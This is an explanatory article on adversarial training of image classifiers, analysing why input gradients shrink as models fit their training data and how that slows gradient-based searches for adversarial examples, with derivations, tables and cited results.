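# Vanishing input gradients late in adversarial training, and why they slow the search for adversarial examples

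## How adversarial training searches for its own attacks

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on a set of labelled examples. Before each adjustment, adversarial training searches for a small change to each example that raises the loss, and then uses the changed examples to adjust the weights. Feng and Paudice (2026) write in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that it is widely regarded as the de facto approach to training robust models.

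The search usually follows the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input with the weights held fixed. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) expect this search to slow down late in training, because the input gradient should approach zero as the loss does. They say this in their closing section but do not prove it. Their theorems concern networks whose weights still have their random starting values.

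### Why the changes need a search

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that a network misclassifies because of an imperceptible change. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random changes are far less damaging. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an optimized distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but half of them were still classified correctly.

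*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why adversarial changes to an image affect a model's output more than random changes of the same size. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m. Changing every pixel by ε, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by εmn. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 and weights of magnitude 0.05, the score rises by about 3.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.14, which is 28 times less.

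Training on random noise protected a network much less than training on adversarial examples in a test by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into the form that most later work uses:

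$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from a data distribution D, and E is the average over D (in practice, over the training set). L is the loss, and δ is the perturbation, a vector with one entry for each entry of x. The label y stays the same when δ changes, on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows.

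The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attack may use, and the subscript p indicates which norm measures that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed inputs form a box around x. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so the allowed inputs form a ball. A common ℓ∞ budget for colour photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

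The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. The clean loss is the loss at δ = 0, and the adversarial loss is the loss at the perturbation the attack found.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem can be solved exactly, without a search. With labels y = ±1, weights w and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the signed score y·wᵀx. The score falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Deep networks have no such formula, and their loss as a function of the perturbation δ can have many local maxima, so training uses an approximate maximum. No perturbation within the budget can give a loss above the true maximum, so an attack can underestimate the network's vulnerability but not overestimate it.

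### From scores to a loss

A classifier's last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. Write z_j for the logit of class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. In terms of logits it depends only on how far the true class is ahead of each of the others:

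$$L = -\ln p_y = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,z_j-z_y}\Big)$$

In this example, a network classifies a picture of a cat as a cat, dog or horse. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is exact up to rounding.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Probabilities | Margin | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 3 | 0.066 |
| Same image after a successful attack | 1, 2, 0 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | −1 | 1.41 |
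| Clean image, much later in training | 12, 3, 0 | 0.99987, 0.00012, 0.00001 | 9 | 0.00013 |

The attack raises the loss about twentyfold and changes the prediction to "dog". In the last row, the logits are three times those in the first, so the prediction is the same but the loss is roughly 500 times smaller. Late in training, when a network fits most of its training examples, it produces outputs like those in the last row for many of them. Networks can also fit attacked training examples. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network and their larger network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images.

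Squared loss skips the softmax and adds up the squared differences between the outputs and their target values. If the targets for the cat picture are (1, 0, 0) and the outputs are (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Deng and colleagues analyse the version for a network with a single output f and target y, which is (y − f)². Squared loss is exactly zero when the outputs equal their targets, whereas cross-entropy only approaches zero as the margin grows without limit.

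### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of training examples, often 128. For each example, the algorithm draws a random starting perturbation δ₀ from within the budget. It then runs the perturbed input forward through the network to get the loss, and backward to get the input gradient. The backward pass is the same backpropagation that ordinary training uses, extended one step further, to the input pixels.

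Next comes the step. In its plainest form, gradient ascent adds a multiple of the input gradient to the perturbation:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big[\,\delta_t + \eta\, \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y)\,\big]$$

Here η is the attack's step size, and t counts the steps. The step uses the raw gradient, so a gradient half as large moves the perturbation half as far. If the step carries the perturbation outside the budget, the projection Proj returns it to the nearest point inside. With an ℓ∞ budget, Proj clips each pixel's change separately, so if ε is 8/255, a change of 9/255 becomes 8/255. With an ℓ2 budget, Proj shrinks a perturbation that is too long to length ε and keeps its direction. Implementations usually also clip the image so that every pixel stays in the valid brightness range.

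The attack search ends after a fixed number of these steps. The algorithm then holds the final perturbation constant, computes the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights once to lower that loss. The network has changed by the next batch, so the search begins again from a new random start.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so this update might not help. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search finds the true inner maximum, the weight gradient there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case objective. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, because common networks have kinks where the derivative jumps and the search finds only an approximate maximum. As empirical evidence that the update still works, they report that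 the adversarial loss on training data fell steadily throughout their runs.

Two attacks appear in almost all of this literature. Goodfellow and colleagues designed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to make adversarial examples with little computation. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger but slower. It takes several smaller steps, with a projection after each, to get closer to the true inner maximum. It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. The PGD of Deng and colleagues uses the raw gradient step above. Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient instead, which makes each step scale-free, meaning its length does not depend on the gradient's size.

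### Why the search has to be fast

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on such examples as impractical at the time because this inner optimization took too much computation.

If each attack takes n₁ steps and training makes n₂ weight updates, the attacks need n₁ × n₂ forward and backward passes. The weight updates add another n₂, so training takes about n₁ + 1 times as long as it would without attacks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives what it calls common settings: batches of 128, 110 passes through the training set, and a ten-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, these settings require about 43,000 weight updates and 430,000 attack steps. A hundred-step attack would increase the number of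 attack steps to 4.3 million.

Measured training times roughly match this arithmetic. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) list 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for training with a seven-step attack, a factor of about seven where counting passes gives eight. More hardware can process many images in parallel, but the steps on any one image have to run in order because each step needs the perturbation from the previous one, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also counts a forward and a backward pass for every inner step in language models, where the attack perturbs internal numerical representations instead of pixels.

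Practitioners fix a small number of search steps in advance. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. They could stop that early because the loss levelled off after a few steps in their experiments. But the standard loop doesn't check that the loss has levelled off. If progress per step falls, the loop still stops after the preset number of steps and updates the weights using whatever perturbation the search has reached. A slower search therefore produces a weaker attack rather than longer training, and the adversarial loss measured during training is too low.

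How much a weaker attack costs is visible in experiments that vary the number of steps. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 56.1% against the single step of FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Shafahi and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, and tested both with a twenty-step attack. The network trained against two-step attacks kept 17.1% accuracy, and the one trained against seven-step attacks kept 22.8%. (The two-step network did better on clean images, at 67.9% against 59.9%.)

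One-step training can fail much more badly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the one-step training attack rises (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, *SORA*, 2026).

Stopping the search early for individual images also has a drawback, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), because it may attack the hard examples too weakly and lower the robustness that training can reach. But reducing computation doesn't always reduce robustness. Shafahi and colleagues use the backward pass of each weight update to improve the perturbation as well, and train on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. With eight repeats, their CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train and kept 46.8% accuracy against the twenty-step attack, slightly more than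 the 45.8% of the network trained with full seven-step attacks.

These comparisons all change the number of steps or how training uses them, but not the size of the gradient. They therefore measure how a weak attack affects training, but don't show that attacks become weak as the loss falls.

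## Why the input gradient shrinks as the model fits

Deng and colleagues base their expectation on the chain rule. For a network with a single output f, the input gradient is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = L'(f)\,\nabla_x f$$

The input gradient is the product of the loss derivative, L′(f), which is how fast the loss changes with the output, and the network Jacobian, ∇ₓf, which is how fast the output changes with the input. The loss derivative goes to zero as the model fits its training data, so Deng and colleagues expect the input gradient to approach zero as well.

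Their convergence theorem rules this situation out by assuming that the loss derivative stays above some positive constant everywhere within the perturbation budget. This assumption is reasonable for a network with random weights, because its outputs are usually far from the labels. But the proof's lower bound on the gradient is proportional to that constant, so the bound weakens as the network fits.

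The chain-rule argument doesn't determine how the Jacobian changes. If the Jacobian grew as fast as the loss derivative shrank, the input gradient would not vanish.

### The gradient in terms of the loss

Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the input gives one term per wrong class, and the factor in front of each term is that class's softmax probability:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i-z_y)$$

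*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the same formula with the true class's term written separately. In the earlier cat example, the factors for "dog" and "horse" sum to 0.064 on the clean image and 0.00013 much later in training.

For any number of classes, the factors add up to 1 − p_y, and p_y equals exp(−L) by the definition of cross-entropy. The triangle inequality then bounds the length of the gradient:

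$$\|\nabla_x L\|\;\le\;\big(1-e^{-L}\big)\,\max_{i\ne y}\|\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)\|$$

For a small loss, 1 − exp(−L) is almost equal to L, so halving the loss roughly halves the bound if the logit gradients stay the same. The length of the input gradient equals the bound when there are two classes, but it can be smaller with more classes because the terms can partly cancel.

For squared loss, L = (y − f)², the gradient is −2(y − f)∇f. Since |y − f| is the square root of L,

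$$\|\nabla_x L\| = 2\sqrt{L}\,\|\nabla_x f\|$$

Under squared loss, the input gradient scales with the square root of the loss, so it shrinks more slowly than under cross-entropy. At a loss of 10⁻⁶, the factor multiplying the Jacobian is 0.002 for squared loss and 0.000001 for cross-entropy. But when squared loss reaches exactly zero, its input gradient is zero too.

The table gives the two-class cross-entropy and the absolute value of its derivative with respect to the margin. The last column gives the corresponding factor for a squared loss of the same value.

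| Margin | Cross-entropy L | Loss derivative (absolute value) | 2√L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.00672 | 0.00669 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000091 |

At margins of 5 or more, the loss and its derivative are nearly equal, and each additional unit of margin divides both by about 2.7.

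### Whether a growing Jacobian can compensate

The simplest way for a network to increase its margins is to multiply all its logits by a factor a > 1. Every prediction stays the same, as Croce and Hein point out, but the Jacobian also grows by a factor of a. For two classes and an original margin of 1, the loss derivative becomes 1/(1 + exp(a)), so the input gradient is

$$\frac{a}{1+e^{a}}$$

times the original logit-difference gradient. This factor is 0.269 at a = 1. It rises slightly to a maximum of 0.278 near a = 1.28, then falls to 0.033 at a = 5, 0.00045 at a = 10 and 4 × 10⁻⁸ at a = 20. The exponential in the denominator overwhelms the growth in the numerator.

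For a general margin m, the factor is a/(1 + exp(am)), which peaks where a is about 1.28/m. For an image with a margin of 0.1, the input gradient therefore grows until the logits are about 13 times their original size. The gradient vanishes only on images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies an image, m is negative, so the loss derivative approaches 1 and the input gradient keeps growing with a.

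*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) found this kind of split in an adversarially trained classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. The lengths of its input gradients on clean images formed two clusters, mostly because misclassified images had large gradients.

Uniform scaling is only one way for the Jacobian to grow, and others can keep the gradient from vanishing. Take a one-dimensional input u, a target y and the output f(u) = y + r + r·sin(u/r²), where r is a small number. At u = 0 the output misses the target by r, so the squared loss is r². The slope there is 1/r, so the input gradient is 2 × r × 1/r = 2, however small r is. The short argument therefore can't be a theorem about all functions. (An attack would gain almost nothing by following this gradient, because the loss never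 exceeds 4r² anywhere.)

A loss can be close to zero and still have a large input gradient only if its curvature is high. Suppose the loss L is never negative and its second derivative in any direction is at most β. A step of length ‖∇L‖/β against the gradient then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). Since the loss can't go below zero, ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2βL, so the gradient must approach zero as the loss does, as long as β stays bounded. This argument doesn't apply to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, because their slopes jump at kinks and no finite β exists.

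For cross-entropy, the Jacobian would have to grow about as fast as 1/L to keep the input gradient constant, but scaling the logits makes it grow only like ln(1/L). Whether real training stays close to the scaling case depends on how the weights evolve.

### How fast margins grow in ordinary training

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answer this for linear classifiers. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Larger weights in that direction always lower the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

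$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls like 1/t.

The logarithm arises because the loss has an exponential tail. When the smallest margin is about ln t, the loss derivative is about exp(−ln t) = 1/t, so each update lengthens the weights by an amount proportional to 1/t. Adding up 1/t over the steps gives ln t again.

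In a linear model, the length of the input gradient is the length of the weight vector times the loss derivative. It therefore decays like (ln t)/t on the examples closest to the boundary. Between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, the weight vector doubles in length, the loss derivative falls a thousandfold, and the input gradient falls about five-hundredfold. The gradient decays faster, like (ln t)/t², on an example whose margin under ŵ is 2 instead of 1.

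Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the norm of its last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5, while its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The last layer thus contributed a factor of about two to the growth of the Jacobian, not counting any growth in the earlier layers, while the loss fell by a factor of about 3,300. Over the same period the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues attribute the rise to validation images that the network still misclassified, because the loss on those images grows with the weights.

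*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the theory to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by cᵏ. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with k equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss falls like 1/(t(ln t)^(2−2/k)) and the norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/k).

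These rates also limit the Jacobian. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is at most a constant times the product of the layers' norms, so it is at most proportional to the k-th power of the total weight norm, which grows like ln t. Multiplying this by the loss shows that the input gradient on training examples decays at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{t\,(\ln t)^{\,1-2/k}}$$

With k = 1, the input gradient shrinks at the linear rate, (ln t)/t. With two layers it shrinks as 1/t, and with more layers it shrinks slightly faster. Under Lyu and Li's assumptions, the Jacobian therefore grows too slowly to keep the input gradient from vanishing.

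The result also doesn't seem to depend on one training algorithm. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that weights grow at least logarithmically even with large constant learning rates. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends late margin maximization in homogeneous networks to a family of steepest-descent methods. The decay is much faster if the learning rate increases as the loss falls. With such a schedule, Lyu and Li's MNIST network reached a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 epochs.

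Weight decay, a common form of regularization that penalizes large weights, keeps the optimal weights finite, so the loss and the input gradient can level off above zero.

### Margin growth under adversarial training

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies a linear classifier for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The loss is exponential, exp(−y·xᵀw), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Let γ be the largest distance that any linear classifier can keep between its boundary and the closest training example, measured in the norm of the attack.

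If the budget ε is smaller than γ, some linear classifier withstands every allowed perturbation. The adversarial loss can then approach zero as the weights grow without limit. If ε is larger than γ, no linear classifier withstands them all, and the adversarial loss has a positive minimum at finite weights, so the loss derivative doesn't vanish across the training set, however long training lasts.

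Li and colleagues prove that when ε is below γ and the attack uses the ℓ2 norm, the adversarial loss falls at least as fast as (ln t)²/t, roughly the rate of ordinary training. But the weight vector grows longer, with a length of about (ln t)/(γ − ε) instead of (ln t)/γ.

This makes the clean loss fall much faster than the adversarial loss. The worst ℓ2 perturbation lowers each example's margin by exactly ε‖w‖, so

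$$L_{\text{clean}} = e^{-\varepsilon\|w\|}\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

With a budget of γ/2, the clean loss falls roughly as 1/t² instead of 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues derive an even faster decrease if the budget approaches γ as the planned number of training steps T increases. The clean loss after T steps is then at most about exp(−μ√T/ln T), where μ is a constant.

In a test of this effect on four points in a plane, with a budget of 0.95γ, the clean loss fell exponentially faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The adversarial loss fell about as fast as the clean loss did in ordinary training. In small neural networks trained to distinguish the digits 2 and 9, with a 20-step search in place of the exact formula, adversarial training again reduced the clean loss faster, most clearly in the narrowest network.

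For exponential loss and a linear model, the input gradient's length is ‖w‖ times the loss. The gradient at the clean image is therefore exp(−ε‖w‖) times the gradient at the worst perturbation, and this ratio shrinks as the weights grow. Li and colleagues' linear experiments use an exact formula for the worst perturbation, so the small gradient doesn't hinder their attack. A search that takes raw gradient steps would have to move out of the flat region.

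The theory is less complete for deep networks. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lyu and Zhu prove that adversarial training of deep linear networks on separable data leads to the maximum-margin direction, and they generalize the result to nonlinear homogeneous networks. Their result is about direction, so it doesn't by itself give a decay rate for the input gradient.

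### A flat start or no adversarial example

A model can have a loss near zero on a clean image and still misclassify a perturbed version of it. Suppose a linear two-class model has a margin of 9 on some image, and the worst perturbation within the budget lowers the margin by 10. The clean loss is 0.00012, but the adversarial loss is 1.31 and the model misclassifies the perturbed image. Because the model is linear, its Jacobian is the same at both points, so the input gradient grows in proportion to the loss derivative. That derivative is 0.00012 at the clean image and 0.73 at the perturbed one, an increase of about 5,900-fold. An attack search that starts near the clean image therefore starts with its smallest gradients, which can make the search take much longer.

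If the true maximum adversarial loss for an image is near zero, gradients may be tiny throughout the allowed region, but a slow search misses no adversarial examples because the region contains none. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, whenever a wrong class's logit reaches the true class's. So if the largest loss within the budget is below ln 2, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify that image.

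Training logs don't show which case holds, because they record the loss at the perturbation the search found, not the true maximum. A robust network would produce a loss of 0.001, but so would a vulnerable network if the search stalled close to its starting point.

### Confidence and insensitivity

The input gradient can be small because the network is so confident that the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is tiny, or because the logits barely respond to the input. Only the second cause makes the network robust.

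Two linear two-class models can have input gradients of the same length but very different distances to the decision boundary. If one has a margin of 10 and a logit-difference gradient of length 100, and the other has a margin of 1 and a logit-difference gradient of length 0.0169, both have an input gradient of length 0.0045. The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the logit-difference gradient, so it is 0.1 for the first model and 59 for the second. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the input gradient but not this distance.

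The same distinction appears in the theory of late training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this phase as increasing the norm of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. In a linear classifier without an intercept, the norm affects only confidence, and the direction determines the boundary. Adversarial training can improve the direction much faster. According to *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), it needs only polynomially many iterations to reach a large margin, while ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many.

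Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues probably found a case of confidence without robustness when they attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ten-step PGD on 10,000 ImageNet images. The attack failed on only 0.25% of the images, and on those the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of its entries' absolute values) was 0.030, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. But the images with tiny gradients had adversarial examples too, because the network's accuracy was zero against AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Extreme confidence would explain the tiny gradients, although gradient norms alone can't prove it. The contrast was weaker in an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, where the average was 546 when the attack failed and 3,983 when it succeeded.

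Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained networks to have small input gradients by adding the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on clean images to the training loss. They ran no attack search. The ℓ1 norm suits an ℓ∞ budget, because moving every pixel by ε along the gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε times that norm. The table shows their results for a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, with accuracy in percent.

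| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 2/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty applies to the whole input gradient, so a network could reduce it just by becoming more confident. The AutoAttack results suggest that this network became less sensitive to its input instead. The method took about 63% as long per batch as adversarial training.

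The gradient penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units trained with the penalty reached 6.8% accuracy against AutoAttack, while the same architecture with smooth GeLU units reached 30.0%. Under adversarial training the two were almost equal, at 31.6% and 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the kinks in ReLU networks, which make the penalty non-differentiable, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reduce it.

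Penalizing the gradient's pattern instead of its size also gave some robustness. A Swin Transformer kept 35.0% accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 after training that aligned the input gradients of its class logits with the edges in each image.

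## How a smaller gradient lengthens the search

A raw gradient step is proportional to the input gradient, so a search that starts at near-zero loss takes very short steps at first. With cross-entropy loss, the search time grows exponentially with the starting margin, but with squared loss it grows only logarithmically as the network's initial error shrinks.

### Time to the decision boundary

For a two-class network with margin z on some image, we assume that the perturbation budget contains a point on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, and that the gradient of the margin with respect to the input has constant length J along the search path. If the steps are small, the search behaves like continuous motion at a speed equal to the length of the input gradient.

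For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−z)), and its derivative with respect to the margin has absolute value 1/(1 + exp(z)). The perturbation therefore moves at speed J/(1 + exp(z)), and each unit of distance lowers the margin by J:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\frac{J^2}{1+e^{z}}$$

Integrating from the starting margin down to zero gives the search time:

$$T=\frac{1}{J^2}\int_0^{z}(1+e^{u})\,du=\frac{z+e^{z}-1}{J^2}$$

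With J = 1, the search time is about 8.4 at a margin of 2, 152 at a margin of 5 and 22,000 at a margin of 10. Distance explains little of this increase. An image with margin 10 is five times as far from the boundary as one with margin 2, but the search takes about 2,600 times as long.

The search spends most of its time near its starting point. From a margin of 10, it needs 63% of its total time to bring the margin down to 9. After half the total time, the loss has risen from 0.000045 to only 0.000091, compared with 0.69 at the boundary. If the attack stops at this halfway point, it returns a perturbation that has hardly changed the loss.

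When the loss L is small, exp(z) is close to 1/L, so T is about 1/(LJ²). Dividing the starting loss by ten therefore multiplies the search time by ten if J stays the same. In the linear classifier that Soudry and colleagues analysed, J grows, but the search time on the images closest to the boundary still rises about 250-fold between training steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 if the attack's budget is large enough.

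Squared loss behaves very differently. Let r be the residual, the absolute difference between a single output and its target, and let J now be the length of that output's gradient. The input gradient has length 2rJ, so the residual grows at a rate proportional to itself:

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=2J^2r,\qquad T=\frac{\ln(r_1/r_0)}{2J^2}$$

Here r₀ is the starting residual and r₁ is the residual at the decision boundary. Each tenfold reduction in r₀ adds about 1.15/J² to the search time. If the targets are 1 and −1, the boundary is at an output of 0 and r₁ is 1. With J = 1, the search takes 1.15 units of time when r₀ is 0.1 and 6.9 when r₀ is one millionth.

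The table compares the two losses at equal starting values. The fourth column is for one network whose logits are all multiplied by a common factor, so the margin and J grow together and the boundary stays at distance 1.

| Starting loss | Margin (cross-entropy) | Time, cross-entropy, J = 1 | Time, cross-entropy, boundary at distance 1 | Time, squared loss, J = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
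| 0.127 | 2 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.00672 | 5 | 152 | 6.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.0000454 | 10 | 22,000 | 220 | 2.5 |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 490 million | 1.2 million | 5.0 |

The growth of J delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. If J starts at 1 and the margin doubles from 5 to 10, J would have to grow twelvefold to keep the search from taking longer, but doubling the logits only doubles J.

A random start helps more with squared loss than with cross-entropy. If a network fits an image exactly under squared loss, the input gradient at the clean image is zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. A random perturbation moves the output off its target, and the residual then grows exponentially. But the perturbation can also move the output past the target, away from the boundary, and gradient ascent then raises the loss by pushing the output even further from the boundary. With cross-entropy,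 a random start has little effect. On an image with 784 pixels and an ℓ2 budget that just reaches the boundary, it typically changes a margin of 10 by about 0.36, which shortens or lengthens the search by a factor of about 1.4.

### How far the constant-J assumption holds

These estimates are still useful if J varies along the path. As long as J stays between two limits, the search time lies between the times for those limits. Doubling J divides the time by four, and adding about 1.4 units of margin cancels that reduction.

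Some measurements suggest that the loss surface around training images can be fairly smooth. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports how far the loss departed from a linear approximation within a budget of 8/255, during adversarial training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The departure was of order 10 when training used attacks of one or two PGD steps, which means the surface was extremely non-linear, but of order 0.1 with four or more steps.

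These results make a roughly constant J more plausible for networks trained against multi-step attacks, but they don't establish it. The measurements are of the loss, not the logits, and a departure of 0.1 is large compared with a clean loss of 0.0001. Even with a constant J, an image could show such a departure, because the loss curves upward as the image's margin falls.

### Why a larger step size is not enough

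The number of attack steps is roughly the search time divided by the step size η. With J = 1, a step size of 0.84 needs 10 steps at a margin of 2, about 180 at a margin of 5 and about 26,000 at a margin of 10. (Computing the first two cases step by step gives 11 and 184, because each step uses the lower speed at its starting point.)

A ten-step attack on an image with margin 5 lowers the margin only to 4.94 and raises the loss from 0.0067 to 0.0071. Running 180 steps instead would multiply the computation in each training iteration by about 16.

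Increasing the step size to about 2,200 would cut the estimate for a margin of 10 to ten steps. But on an image with margin 2, the first step would then be long enough to lower the margin by 262 without the budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection would return the perturbation to the surface of the ball. This does no harm for a linear classifier, because the first step already points to the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient's direction can change across the ball, and steps this large jump between distant points on its surface, so the search loses the small corrections that distinguish PGD from a one-step attack.

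Even within the search from margin 10, no constant step size η suits the whole path, because the loss derivative grows about 11,000-fold between that margin and the boundary. With η = 2,200, the first step lowers the margin by 0.1. By the thirteenth step, only 4.3 units of margin remain, but the step would lower it by 31.

Raising the step size gradually during training wouldn't solve the problem either, because margins differ between images. At J = 1, the first step on an image with margin 2 is about 2,600 times as long as on an image with margin 10. If all the logits double, the margins become 4 and 20, and the ratio rises to almost nine million. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) describes the same effect when weights are trained with logistic loss. If two examples' normalized margins differ by a fixed amount, the ratio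 of their gradient contributions grows exponentially as the weights grow.

In weight training, a larger step can compensate for a vanishing gradient. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves this for linear models with exponential loss. With a fixed step size, the gap between the classifier's margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/ln t, where t is the number of updates. Normalizing the gradient, which amounts to raising the step size as the gradient shrinks, improves the rate to (ln t)/√t. One step size can compensate here because weight training follows a single gradient for the whole training set. An attack follows a separate gradient for each image, so it would need a separate step size for each, which scale-free steps in effect provide.

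### The convergence theorem of Deng and colleagues

Deng and colleagues asked why PGD finds adversarial examples in so few steps. They describe their answer as the first convergence analysis of this kind of search on a neural network. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output:

$$f(x+\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma\big(w_i^{T}(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\ln(1+e^{u})$$

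The function σ is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Each entry of the hidden weights w is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each output weight a is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. These are common starting values, and the weights stay fixed during the attack. The attack uses raw-gradient PGD on squared loss and keeps the perturbation within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε.

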